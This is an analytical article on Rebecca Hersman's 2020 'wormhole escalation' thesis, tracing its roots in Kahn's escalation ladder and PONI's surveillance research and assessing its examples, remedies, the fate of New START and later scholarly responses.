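# Rebecca Hersman's "wormhole escalation" thesis on emerging technologies and nuclear crises

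## From Kahn's ladder to PONI's study of surveillance technology, 1965 to March 2020

Wormhole escalation is a term in nuclear strategy for a sudden, unintended passage from low-level hostility, such as a disinformation campaign, to a crisis that threatens a state's survival or its nuclear forces. Rebecca Hersman, an American defense policy specialist, proposed it in her July 2020 article *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*. Hersman was deputy assistant secretary of defense for countering weapons of mass destruction from 2009 to 2015. She then joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, where she directed the Project on Nuclear Issues (PONI), its program on nuclear weapons policy.

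Hersman's article responded to two ideas that strategists had worked with since the 1960s: that conflict escalates step by step, as if up a ladder, and that nuclear stalemate keeps small wars from growing. It also drew on two years of PONI research into surveillance technology.

### Kahn's ladder

The ladder comes from the American strategist Herman Kahn's 1965 book *On Escalation*. It has 44 rungs in seven groups. The Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces Kahn's descriptions of them. Rung 1 is an "ostensible crisis," in which governments talk of crisis without quite meaning it. At rung 5, one side makes a show of force. Rung 12 is a large conventional war, with heavy casualties but no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. At rung 15, "barely nuclear war," a nuclear weapon goes off by accident or without authority, or one side uses one deliberately and pretends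 otherwise. Rung 44 is "spasm war," in which a nation fires its total arsenal for maximum destruction, according to The Harvard Crimson's 1965 review of the book.

Much of the ladder covers escalation after the first nuclear explosion. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, counts almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons after rung 15. Kahn wanted to show that a nuclear war might proceed in stages, with places to stop, whereas most people imagined a single rush to disaster.

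Kahn meant the ladder as a list of a strategist's options, not a prediction that crises go up one rung at a time. In passages from the book collected by the Hudson Institute, the think tank he co-founded, he calls it a "methodological device" and writes that many paths lead from a minor crisis to all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed." He also used the image of an elevator in a department store with seven floors, where leaders choose among the options on each floor. He treated the order of the rungs as provisional. He put limited attacks on cities' populations at rung 29, for example, but thought they would probably belong much higher in a crisis of the mid-1960s. Critics would later say that Hersman read him too rigidly, but Kahn did call the paths "relatively continuous," and Hersman disputes that continuity.

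Kahn also accounted for what strategists now call the gray zone, hostile action below open military combat. His rung 8 covers clandestine or unattributed acts meant to confuse, discredit or demoralize an opponent, and a covert influence campaign would fit there fairly easily. Hersman and Kahn disagree about how far rung 8 is from the top.

### What kept small wars small

A firebreak is a clear boundary, technical or simply understood, that keeps a conventional war from becoming a nuclear one. Kahn took the word from Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official, who used it for a "recognizable, qualitative distinction" that both sides in a war could see and agree on. Kahn thought that once fighting had started, the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them was easier to define than any other. He thought two or three uses would badly weaken that line.

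A second safeguard, alongside firebreaks, was the secure second strike, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Missile submarines hiding at sea are the usual example. If both sides have this ability, neither gains by striking first, and neither has a reason to hurry in a crisis.

Strategists use the term "stability-instability paradox" for the idea that when neither side can win a nuclear war, both feel freer to fight at lower levels. In the standard version, as Trager describes it in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024), rivals who build secure second-strike forces feel safer starting conventional wars, and such wars become more frequent. The idea dates to at least 1956, when Trager finds a clear statement of it by the British strategist Liddell Hart. Hersman credits the political scientist Glenn Snyder with first proposing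 it in 1965, but Trager notes that Snyder never used the name. In his own essay, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2010), Snyder says other strategists often made the point that the more stable the strategic balance of terror, the less stable the overall balance at lower levels of violence. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, later made nearly the same point as a matter of degree, saying that to the extent that the balance is stable at the level of all-out nuclear war, it becomes less stable at lower levels.

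The paradox predicts more small wars, but it also suggests that they need not grow. Hersman lists habits that helped during the Cold War, such as staying out of the adversary's central territory, fighting through third parties and keeping lines of communication open. All of this depends on each side being able to tell a small war from the start of a large one, the ability PONI set out to examine.

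### Three pathways to escalation

In March 2020 PONI published the CSIS report *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the product of a two-year study with the Nuclear Policy Working Group at the University of California, Berkeley. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded it. The report is about situational awareness, the ability to see what an adversary is doing and to tell real attacks from false alarms.

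Strategists had long assumed that more surveillance was better. *When Is More Actually Less?* (Hersman and Stadler 2019), an interim account of the research, explains why that assumption was reasonable during the Cold War. Radars, satellites and underwater microphones worked from long range, detected attacks without trying to predict them, and dealt almost exclusively with nuclear forces. Newer tools often have to enter an adversary's airspace, waters or computer networks, and the same tool may serve both a conventional battle and a nuclear alert. Hersman, Younis and colleagues examined 28 such technologies, including drone swarms, small satellites, cyber exploits and AI software, and rated them for risks such as intrusiveness, secrecy and vulnerability to attack. They then described three ways the tools could make a crisis worse: provocation, entanglement and information complexity.

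Surveillance can itself be provocative. If one state flies a surveillance drone over another during a crisis, the second state may treat the border crossing as an act of war or see the flight as scouting for a strike. It can shoot the drone down at little apparent risk, since nobody is aboard, and the first state must then accept the loss or retaliate. Something similar happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone. President Trump reportedly authorized strikes in response, then called them off.

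A successful drone flight is also risky because, if the drone finds the other side's mobile missiles, the government that sent it has a reason to destroy them before they move. A small nuclear state such as North Korea may suspect this and feel that it must use its weapons or lose them. Hersman and colleagues acknowledge that surveillance can also calm a crisis by confirming that the other side is not preparing to attack.

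Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional weapons, sensors or communications, so that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. Here the study built on the work of James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes several forms of entanglement. For instance, China's DF-26 missile reportedly takes either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and some American and Russian ports host submarines both with and without nuclear weapons. Hersman and her co-authors extended the idea to surveillance itself. An underwater drone that tracks attack submarines may also find submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and the navy being watched cannot tell which kind the drone's operator is looking for.

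Early-warning satellites are the clearest case. Until the mid-1980s the United States used them only to detect launches of nuclear missiles. The Space-Based Infrared System, which succeeded them, also cues missile defenses and gathers technical intelligence. In a conventional war between the United States and China, China could attack these satellites to help its conventional missiles get past American missile defenses in the region, which get warning from the satellites. Hersman and colleagues report that some Chinese experts have argued that China should consider doing this.

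The same satellites would also detect nuclear missiles heading for the American homeland, so officials in Washington may wrongly conclude that China attacked the satellites to prepare for a nuclear strike. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, calls this error "misinterpreted warning."

He also describes a pressure to escalate that does not depend on error. American plans for nuclear war include limiting the damage by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting others in flight, which requires working satellites and communications. If these start to fail, officials may act before they lose the option, even if they do not expect a nuclear attack soon. Acton and colleagues suggest that the United States might then strike anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or issue nuclear threats. China, afraid for its own arsenal, might disperse its mobile missiles, and Washington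 might mistake that for preparation to fire. In a later preface, Acton stresses that he does not think damage limitation would work against China or Russia. The danger comes from leaders' reluctance to give it up.

Both countries keep a secure second strike throughout this sequence, yet the war still escalates. This challenges the reassuring half of the stability-instability paradox. Hersman and colleagues say the paradox's durability may now be in question, because separate conventional and nuclear systems had helped keep the two kinds of war apart. They do not expect governments to separate the systems again, since modern forces depend too heavily on sharing them. The reasoning is plausible, but every step after China's attack is conjecture. The sequence also starts with a shooting war, so it shows how a conventional war could turn nuclear. That is a smaller step than the one from disinformation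 to the nuclear brink that Hersman would propose four months later.

Information complexity affects the government conducting the surveillance. More sensors produce more data, faster and of uneven quality, and leaders faced with this may freeze or fall back on what they already believe. Hersman and her co-authors take an example from the strategist Paul Bracken. In 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, a Soviet fleet exercise, the crash of a British jet in Syria and mistaken radar reports together made it look as if the Soviet Union was about to intervene in Egypt.

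AI could help sort so much information, but it may flag a pattern that no analyst recognizes. A skeptical official may then dismiss the pattern, while an enthusiast may accept it with no way to check it. An official who acts on it may have to defend in public a decision that nobody can fully explain. The study also mentions deepfakes as a new source of misperception. It relies heavily on consumer research and laboratory tasks for the effects of overload, so it is uncertain how far those findings apply to a nuclear crisis.

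### The exercises of 2019

PONI had few real crises to test these ideas against, so between February and October 2019 it ran eight tabletop exercises, discussion-based games in which participants play officials. Nearly 150 people took part, including senior policy experts, young scholars and military operators. The venues included Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Kings Bay naval base.

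Five sessions used a scenario about Taiwan. After a close encounter between Chinese and Taiwanese naval vessels, China demands that Taiwan's navy leave the strait, American ships near Taiwan report satellite navigation errors, and several American satellites stop providing images. The other three used one about a Korean crisis that has already turned violent. North Korea has attacked a South Korean island, taken 50 marines hostage and sent troops across the demilitarized zone.

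Each session had two teams. A technology team, standing in for the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon's collectors, proposed ways to gather information. A policy team, playing a committee of senior officials, voted on each proposal and could attach conditions. The technologists could argue their case but had no vote. The Project on Nuclear Issues reported these approvals, among others:

| Option | China scenario | North Korea scenario |
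|---|---|---|
| Drones | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| AI analysis tools | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Cyber exploits | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 |

The study's figures for crewed aircraft and underwater vehicles differ between its table and its text, so they are of little use.

The main finding was that the policy players were far more cautious than the technologists expected. The technology teams found some of the policy players' decisions "irrational," because armed forces routinely use the same tools in conventional wars. The policy players cared a great deal about borders and approved drones only with limits on where they could fly. Even in the Korean scenario, with fighting already under way, they were reluctant to send drones over the North. They worried less about underwater vehicles, because a government can quietly ignore the loss of one, while the public destruction of an aircraft might force a president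 to respond. They also worried about cyber operations against command systems, because no group could find a good way to separate nuclear command from conventional command.

Players in the Korean scenario were more willing to probe North Korea's nuclear command systems, and one thought it would be "deeply irresponsible" not to gather all the information they could. AI tools won approval in eight votes out of nine, which is a little surprising given the mistrust of AI that Hersman and Stadler had reported from the earlier sessions. This is partly because players attached conditions to their approval. They wanted the software tested before any crisis, and they wanted operators to have high confidence in it. Players were probably also more willing to approve AI tools because analysis software does not have to cross a border.

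If real officials behaved like this, provocation would be less likely than the study's theory suggests, at least from the American side. Hersman and Stadler worried instead that leaders who refuse to look will "fly blind" and miscalculate for lack of information. They may be right, but no exercise showed missing information leading to a worse decision later.

The votes are weak evidence. The Project on Nuclear Issues says it did not design the exercises to produce replicable, quantifiable data. The counts are of proposals, not groups, and all 25 drone votes on North Korea came from three sessions. Some of the players' caution also came from following instructions, since the president's guidance was to protect American interests while avoiding escalation in the China scenario and to avoid a wide conventional war in the Korean one. The players were deciding how to collect intelligence, not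 whether to use force or nuclear weapons.

The largest gap is the adversary's perspective. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* acknowledges that American decisionmakers have few tools for understanding how nuclear-armed adversaries see these technologies, and that they fall back on assumptions an adversary might not share. The exercises could not fill this gap because both teams played Americans. The study's description of the design includes no team for China or North Korea, so no one played an adversary who might misread a drone.

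## The July 2020 article: its argument, examples and remedies

Hersman's *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, is about what an adversary can make a government and its citizens believe, whereas PONI's study was about what governments can see in a crisis. Hersman opens with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the 13-day standoff between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. She suggests that if it happened today, online trolls with a Soviet script would be trying to turn Americans against Kennedy while he was still deciding what to do.

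### What counts as a wormhole

In physics, a wormhole is a hypothetical shortcut between two distant regions of space-time. In Hersman's metaphor, states "could inadvertently enter and suddenly traverse between sub-conventional and strategic levels of conflict." Sub-conventional conflict is another name for the gray zone. The strategic level includes any threat to a state's survival, so a country could pass through a wormhole without anyone using a nuclear weapon.

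Taken literally, the definition sets four conditions: the escalation must be sudden, be unintended, reach the strategic level, and skip the steps in between, above all conventional war. Hersman does not apply these conditions to her examples, and none of the examples meets all four. This does not refute her thesis, since she mostly writes about what "may" or "could" happen, but it does make the thesis a warning about the future.

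She also proposes a "new nuclear paradox," which is less reassuring than the stability-instability paradox. She thinks that as nuclear-armed states compete in the gray zone, the risk of a strategic crisis may rise even while the risk of conventional war between them falls. Russia and China avoid open battle with the stronger American military and compete by other means. Those means now reach deep inside a rival's territory, which Cold War rivals tried to leave alone, and they rely on online surrogates whom no government fully controls. Rivals also have no shared sense of how serious such attacks are, so one side may treat as grave an attack the other considers minor.

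Hersman asks what would happen if gray-zone tactics had "strategic-level effects," such as paralyzing a country's leadership through social media and cyberattacks. But a campaign can be strategic in the sense that it damages a country's institutions without bringing anyone closer to nuclear war. Russia's interference in the 2016 American election, which she cites, was arguably an attack on American institutions, and it caused no nuclear crisis. A wormhole opens only if the victim also responds at the strategic level, and Hersman says little about why it would.

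### How disinformation could start a crisis

The simplest of the four mechanisms Hersman describes is a fake so convincing that leaders act on it before anyone exposes it. She is thinking mainly of deep fakes, which she defines as realistic audio and video forgeries made with machine learning.

Her example comes from Lithuania, where four American Stryker armored vehicles collided on a road during an exercise in June 2018. A blog post made to look like a popular Lithuanian news site claimed that the Americans had killed a child. It carried a picture of soldiers near a small body and a crushed bicycle. Hersman calls the picture a deep fake, but it does not fit her definition. It was a still image, and Keller's *Did An Army Stryker Run Down A Child In Lithuania* (2018) calls it "clearly photoshopped." Air Force Times' *Ever heard of deep fake technology* (2018), a version of the article that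 Hersman cites, calls it a "doctored image" and treats deep fakes as a separate technology still to come. Lithuanian media quickly debunked the story, and no leader acted hastily because of it.

A better example, which Hersman does not use, is a false tweet that an explosion had injured Barack Obama. It wiped out $130 billion in stock value, according to Vosoughi, Roy and Aral in *The spread of true and false news online*. The loss was sudden, but traders can act on a rumor within seconds, while a government can check whether its president is hurt.

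The next mechanism works through public pressure. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of systems through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. Hersman is concerned with what she calls the "front door," meaning campaigns that destroy public trust in NC3 or in the president. Such campaigns don't involve hacking into NC3, the threat analysts have long worried about. The United States designed NC3 for security, speed and secrecy, and the public knows little about how it works. If a rumor spread in a crisis that American warning satellites had failed, officials might not be able to rebut it without revealing secrets.

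This is probably her most original idea. Such pressure might make a president act too early, but she says it could also make a leader resist a necessary response. Her evidence is an analogy with arguments over face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, and we can't tell from it which reaction is more likely in a nuclear crisis.

Disinformation can also work by volume, when conflicting stories leave officials unable to tell which are true. Hersman's example is the 2018 poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. In *Weaponising news*, Ramsay and Robertshaw found 138 separate narratives about the affair in 735 articles that the Russian state-linked outlets RT and Sputnik published over four weeks. Some disputed that Novichok, the nerve agent Britain had identified, existed. Others attributed the Western response to "Russophobia." Ramsay and Robertshaw call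 the narratives "often contradictory," while Hersman calls them contradictory without the qualifier.

The analysis covered what the two outlets published, which cannot show how many readers believed it. The disinformation also did not prevent a strong response, since Western countries expelled over 150 Russian diplomats within those same weeks. Several EU states held back, and Hersman thinks that without Britain's efforts against disinformation the outcome "could easily have tilted the other way." That would have meant a milder response to Russia, so the case suggests that disinformation can shield an attacker from retaliation, which is nearly the opposite of sudden escalation. Confusion might still be dangerous because, according to Hersman, democratic leaders who lack their citizens' confidence have more to prove.

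Finally, a state could recruit part of another country's population, with or without their knowledge, to defy their own government. It could prepare these "sleeper cells" long before a crisis and activate them when one began. Hersman's example is the February 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan.

### India and Pakistan, February 2019

On February 14, 2019, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitaries in Jammu and Kashmir. India was about to hold a national election, and a rumor spread on WhatsApp that a leader of the opposition Congress party had offered money to the bomber's family. The ruling Bharatiya Janata Party had 1.2 million volunteers running its social media campaign, and Hersman says this helped false stories spread. On February 26, Indian jets struck what India said were terrorist bases at Balakot in Pakistan. Pakistan sent planes to bomb Indian-administered Kashmir, shot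 down an Indian MiG-21 in an air battle and captured its pilot. The crisis then subsided.

The crisis arguably met only one of the four conditions, suddenness, and even then twelve days passed between the bombing and India's airstrike. Both governments ordered their strikes deliberately. The crisis went from a terrorist attack to an airstrike, a reprisal and an air battle, much as one would expect a crisis to climb Kahn's ladder. Hersman writes that the two countries came to the brink of "a broader military conflict," but she reports no move by either to ready its nuclear forces.

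It is also unclear how much the disinformation mattered. The rumors Hersman describes were about the election, and she gives no evidence that they influenced India's decision to strike. She also writes that Facebook removed hundreds of fake accounts linked to Indian parties and Pakistan's military "in the days following the attack," but the news report she cites is dated April 1, more than six weeks later.

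Her stronger point is that the two countries could not agree on simple facts. India said its pilot had shot down a Pakistani F-16 before losing his own plane. Two American defense officials then said the United States had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing. The Indian Air Force answered that radio signatures confirmed the kill.

This confusion may have helped to end the crisis, because each government could tell its public that it had won. Hersman acknowledges this but thinks a peace that rests on incompatible stories is "borrowed time." She expects each side to use more disinformation in the next crisis, a pattern she calls "disinformation racing." The two countries fought again in 2025.

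### How fast falsehoods travel

Hersman argues that governments cannot easily stop an information war once they start it, because the people who spread its stories have their own motives. She supports this with a 2018 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study by Vosoughi and colleagues. They collected about 126,000 rumor cascades, unbroken chains of retweets from a single tweet, from 2006 to 2017. Fact-checking organizations had already rated each rumor true, false or mixed. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and users were 70 percent more likely to retweet a falsehood.

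Hersman overstates these results in two ways. She writes that falsehoods travel "exponentially faster," but a sixfold difference in time isn't exponential. She also presents the claim that new social technologies speed up the sharing of information as a finding. Vosoughi and colleagues assumed this, and they compared true stories with false ones, not Twitter with older media.

They also found that automated accounts sped up true and false stories equally, so human users explain the difference. That fits Hersman's point about unwitting surrogates better than her warnings about bots. But *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) points out that people who share a story do not necessarily believe it. It also quotes a 2021 follow-up by Juul and Ugander, who concluded that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how infectious they are. Retweets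 are poor evidence of what officials believe, and a nuclear crisis depends heavily on the beliefs of a small number of them.

### Weapons and sensors with two missions

The second of Hersman's three routes is entanglement. *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* largely follows the PONI study here but adds more about weapons. Hersman writes that all nuclear-capable aircraft in American, Chinese, Russian, Indian and Pakistani service also have conventional roles. Russia has ground-launched cruise missiles with both roles, and analysts suspect the same of several Indian and Pakistani missiles. As with China's DF-26, an enemy that detects one of these missiles on the move may not know whether to expect a nuclear or a conventional attack.

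She also points out that conventional sensors may come to be used for nuclear warning. Hypersonic weapons and long-range cruise missiles can evade the radars and satellites that the United States relies on to warn of a nuclear attack. To detect these weapons, the United States may need conventional surveillance systems, including ones that are more intrusive or more visible to the adversary. An enemy that destroyed one of these systems to win a conventional battle would also weaken US nuclear warning, perhaps without knowing it.

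Such an escalation begins in a conventional war, or on the edge of one, so it does not skip the conventional step, though it could well be unintended and could reach the strategic level quickly. Hersman defines wormhole escalation as starting in sub-conventional conflict, and she stretches that definition when she says that wormholes also exist between the conventional and strategic levels. A better name for this danger is inadvertent escalation, in which one side does not expect the other to see its act as escalatory. Acton had already analyzed it in detail.

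### Regional nuclear powers

The last route to escalation that Hersman describes involves countries with small arsenals and the allies of countries with large ones. She argues that small nuclear states may take bigger risks if they expect a great power to rescue them. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan became open nuclear powers, Pakistan tried to seize land in the Kargil area of Kashmir. President Clinton called both countries' leaders and sent a senior military commander and a diplomat to Islamabad. At the height of the crisis, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, insisted on meeting Clinton, and the United States helped Pakistan back down. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, later wrote that the world had been closer to nuclear confrontation than during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

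If Talbott was right, the Kargil conflict reached the strategic level, which no other case in the article clearly does. But Pakistan started it deliberately, and the danger grew out of conventional fighting. The evidence of Pakistan's motive is also thin. Sharif's insistence on a meeting shows that Pakistan wanted help once it was in trouble, but not that it had counted on help when it sent its troops.

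Allies may also take risks because a great power protects them. Hersman borrows the political scientist Barry Posen's term "reckless drivers" for such states. She mentions Japan, South Korea, the NATO members closest to Russia, and India, which is a US partner but not a treaty ally. In these cases the United States would "get pulled through" a wormhole rather than open one itself. She describes no case where this has happened.

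Her argument about small states' arsenals is stronger. A country such as North Korea may not be able to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, so in a crisis "the first move is also the only move." If its leaders thought an attack was coming, they might fire in response to an ambiguous warning, before any conventional war had begun. This scenario comes closer to a true wormhole than anything else in the article, though disinformation would be only one of many possible triggers.

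Hersman says that a stable second strike requires enough territory for the regime to have some chance of surviving. This is stricter than the usual definition, because a small country with nuclear missiles on submarines could retaliate even after losing most of its territory.

She also thinks openness can be dangerous when arsenals are small. Transparency calmed relations between the United States and Russia, but Israel deliberately keeps its nuclear capabilities ambiguous. A hack or leak that exposed them could upset a balance that depends on this ambiguity.

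### What AI does in the argument

Hersman treats AI mainly as a tool of persuasion, and she does not warn that machines might decide to use nuclear weapons. AI can produce deep fakes and find the people most receptive to a message, such as residents near a sensitive site or members of military communities. Adversaries could also use it to single out arms control inspectors and negotiators for bribes or blackmail. In military use, AI can help analysts process sensor data faster, so that governments find an adversary's forces sooner. This makes conventional weapons more precise and could worry a state whose missiles survive by hiding.

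The AI part of Hersman's thesis was a forecast in 2020, since her historical cases involved almost no AI. Party volunteers helped spread false stories in India, RT and Sputnik published theirs as news articles, and the Lithuanian forgery was an edited photograph.

One of her technical claims is hard to follow. She writes that computational propaganda, meaning disinformation that people and automated accounts spread on social media, "may make it easier to bypass online encryption algorithms," and that attackers could then alter articles on trustworthy news sites. Her citation there supports only the definition of computational propaganda. Propaganda does not weaken encryption, though a deceptive message might trick someone into giving up a password. She mentions quantum computing in the previous sentence, and a powerful quantum computer could break some kinds of encryption, so she may have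 combined two separate ideas.

### Remedies, and what became of New START

Hersman has little hope of separating nuclear from conventional systems, so she proposes ways to live with the risk. She argues that societies should learn to recognize and report manipulation before a crisis, much as they learned to report suspicious packages. Senior officials should practice making decisions in realistic exercises with confusing information, and governments should widen their talks on strategic stability to include the risks of disinformation.

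Hersman does not expect these measures to be enough, and says that closing wormholes will require limits that rivals agree on. She wants norms for information and cyber warfare but does not say what they would forbid. She also says that states can hide their role in such attacks and lose control of the people who spread them. Both problems would make a norm very difficult to enforce.

She is more specific about arms control, where she favors a proposal by the scholar Heather Williams for flexible agreements in which the two sides limit different things and adjust the limits over time. She also suggests that open-source information could partly replace inspectors if someone can guarantee it is authentic. *The Aftermath*, which the Federation of American Scientists wrote when New START expired, includes a similar idea, in which countries would use national or commercial satellites to check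 each other's missiles and bombers.

By 2020, New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowing each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Hersman thought its expiration in February 2021 was "nearly unavoidable." In late 2020, Russia rejected President Trump's proposal for a short extension with new conditions. But two weeks after taking office, President Biden agreed with President Vladimir Putin to a full five-year extension, just before the treaty would have expired.

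In early 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, demanding that the United States end its support for Ukraine, and both countries stopped exchanging data. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Trump posted that day that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty," but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next* (2026) points out that no negotiations were under way.

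The wider stability talks have not gone much better. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear weapons in November 2023, but the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* notes that they did not continue the dialogue. China suspended the talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations.

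## First responses, PONI's follow-up papers and the war in Ukraine, 2020 to 2023

Hersman explained her objection to Kahn's ladder in a talk to the National Defence Academy of Latvia on October 15, 2020, three months after her article came out. PONI published her opening remarks under the article's title, *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*. She granted that many people had dismissed the "false precision" of the ladder's 44 rungs. But she argued that strategists had absorbed its picture of an orderly, almost predictable climb anyway, and that many of their ideas about deterrence still depend on it. She offered the wormhole, taken from physics and science fiction, as a better metaphor.

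Scholars began citing the article within a year, though mostly in footnotes. The sharpest early criticism concerned entanglement, which was the least original part of Hersman's argument.

### An objection to entanglement

Kroenig and Massa's *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists Hersman's article among 16 important works on entanglement. In their main argument they quote her once, on "unexpected escalatory effects." They include the quotation with several others from theorists who, in their view, never explain why a leader would choose to start a nuclear war.

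Kroenig and Massa think most of these theorists assume that a state that fears for its nuclear weapons must use them or lose them. They call this a false dilemma. A frightened government could also surrender, negotiate, retaliate with conventional forces, or hide its missiles and send its submarines to sea. Firing first at the United States would be worse than any of these, because it would invite the attack the government feared.

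Kroenig and Massa also doubt that a leader would have time to launch. If radar picks up a bomber 100 kilometers away, flying at 1,000 kilometers an hour, officials have about six minutes to identify the plane, reach the leader, get a decision, send the order and launch. They add that weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles may help to keep the peace, because they give an enemy more targets to find and so make it harder to destroy a whole arsenal in one strike.

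This is a good argument against the idea that a rational leader would fire on an ambiguous warning, and it weakens Hersman's claim that for a small nuclear state the first move is also the only one. It is less effective against wormholes, because several of the alternatives Kroenig and Massa suggest, such as putting nuclear bombers on alert, making veiled nuclear threats or attacking in space, could take a crisis to the strategic level as Hersman defines it. They also concede that a state that puts its forces on alert, or lets more officers order a launch, might have a nuclear accident. Still, they are right that she does not explain the last step, from a strategic crisis to nuclear use.

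### James Johnson on AI and disinformation

James Johnson, a lecturer at the University of Aberdeen and a member of PONI's mid-career program, made an argument closer to Hersman's. His *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) cites her article in only two notes, one for the idea that a new nuclear age has begun and the other for a sentence about digital "sleeper cells."

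Johnson takes his framework from Barry Posen, who at the end of the Cold War identified three causes of inadvertent escalation. States mistake each other's defensive measures for offensive ones, commanders cannot see clearly what is happening in a war, and armed forces favor offensive plans. Johnson asks how AI would affect each cause. If AI helps one side find mobile missiles and submarines, for example, the other side may mistake a conventional operation for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

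AI could also make the confusion worse. During a crisis between India and Pakistan, for example, a third party could spread false reports of a nuclear explosion or of missiles leaving their bases. A populist leader who follows social media closely might mistake a campaign by fake accounts for public opinion and feel unable to back down. Johnson gives two precedents, neither of which started a military crisis. In 2017 American forces in South Korea received fake text and Facebook messages ordering an evacuation, and in 2018 people in Hawaii received a mistaken alert that a missile was on its way.

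Unlike Hersman, Johnson still finds the escalation ladder useful. He thinks AI adds rungs to it and creates "potential shortcuts up (and down)." He is mainly concerned with how a conventional conflict could turn nuclear, whereas Hersman's wormhole skips the conventional stage. His version is easier to defend because a shortcut can skip a few rungs without connecting the bottom of the ladder to the top.

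He calls the effect of these techniques in a nuclear crisis "empirically untested," and he notes that a disinformation campaign might instead push a leader to make peace.

He is less careful about the India-Pakistan crisis of 2019. In the journal article he writes that disinformation promoted calls for retaliation against Pakistan, but in a shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point he writes that inflamed emotions and rhetoric "led to military retaliation." The disinformation he describes in most detail is the election rumor that Hersman had used, which is not evidence of why the Indian government acted. His account therefore adds little independent support for hers.

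### PONI's follow-up papers

Hersman used the term again in October 2021 in *The Adversary Gets a Vote*, which she wrote with her PONI colleague Reja Younis. The paper is mainly a warning about "information dominance," the American military's ambition to know far more than its rivals do. In July 2021 US Northern Command, which defends North America, ran experiments that combined sensors around the world with AI and cloud computing. Its commander, General Glen VanHerck, said such a system could give commanders more time to decide.

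Hersman and Younis accept that better information can prevent mistakes, but they worry about how rivals will react. A system built to deter conventional attacks by watching everything may also find a rival's mobile missiles and perhaps, one day, its submarines. In peacetime, the rival may respond by building more weapons, or weapons that are harder to track. Hersman and Younis see China's growing arsenal and Russia's hypersonic missiles partly as such responses. In a crisis, a rival may prepare to use its nuclear weapons early, as PONI's 2020 study had warned.

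The paper discusses wormhole escalation in only one paragraph, which suggests that it may describe future conflicts better than older models do. The paper gives no new example, and the rest of its argument would work without the concept, because a country that fears for its hidden missiles would be nervous even without disinformation.

Hersman and Younis go further than the article in one respect when they write that firebreaks, and the ladder-based thinking behind them, "may be a relic of the past." This is too strong. A firebreak needs only one line that both sides recognize, such as the one between conventional and nuclear weapons, not a ladder of 44 rungs. Hersman and Younis also suggest that rivals could agree not to attack certain surveillance systems, which would itself be a firebreak.

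Two other PONI reports took up other parts of the article. In November 2021, Hersman published *Influence and Escalation* with Eric Brewer, Maxwell Simon and Lindsey Sheppard. It covers Russian and Chinese influence operations, which are closer to the center of her thesis. According to CSIS's summary, these operations increasingly involve the infrastructure, institutions and elites of the United States or its close allies, so existing assumptions about how far they could escalate "may not prove sound," a more cautious claim than the one in the 2020 article.

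*Integrated Arms Control in an Era of Strategic Competition*, published in January 2022, continues the article's discussion of remedies. Hersman wrote it with Heather Williams, whose idea of flexible agreements she had recommended in 2020, and Suzanne Claeys. They ask whether arms control can keep up with changes in technology and geopolitics when governments have less control over verification.

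Hersman left PONI in 2022 to become director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction. Williams succeeded her at PONI.

### The thesis in South Asia

Syed Ali Zia Jaffery discusses the thesis at much greater length in an essay on India and Pakistan for PONI's website. He endorses most of it, agreeing that gray-zone attacks can threaten a state from below and so challenge the reassuring half of the stability-instability paradox. Pakistan has deep sectarian divisions, and Jaffery writes that in 2020 most of the accounts inciting sectarian violence there turned out to operate from India. He thinks exploiting these divisions could hurt Pakistan more than an airstrike would, and would be harder to deter.

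Jaffery also suggests why the victim of such a campaign would respond at the strategic level, a question Hersman mostly leaves open. He argues that neither India nor Pakistan is good at deterring such attacks, so each would fall back on its existing military threats and might use far too much force. He quotes Rabia Akhtar's proposal that Pakistan redesign its conventional and nuclear thresholds, and adds that the new red lines could include social unrest, an information blackout or a massive cyberattack on important institutions.

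This is a plausible way for a wormhole to open, though not the one Hersman had in mind. If Pakistan announced that social unrest stirred up from abroad could bring a nuclear response, it would create the shortcut on purpose. The danger would then be that India doubted the threat, or that Pakistan blamed India for unrest that had started at home.

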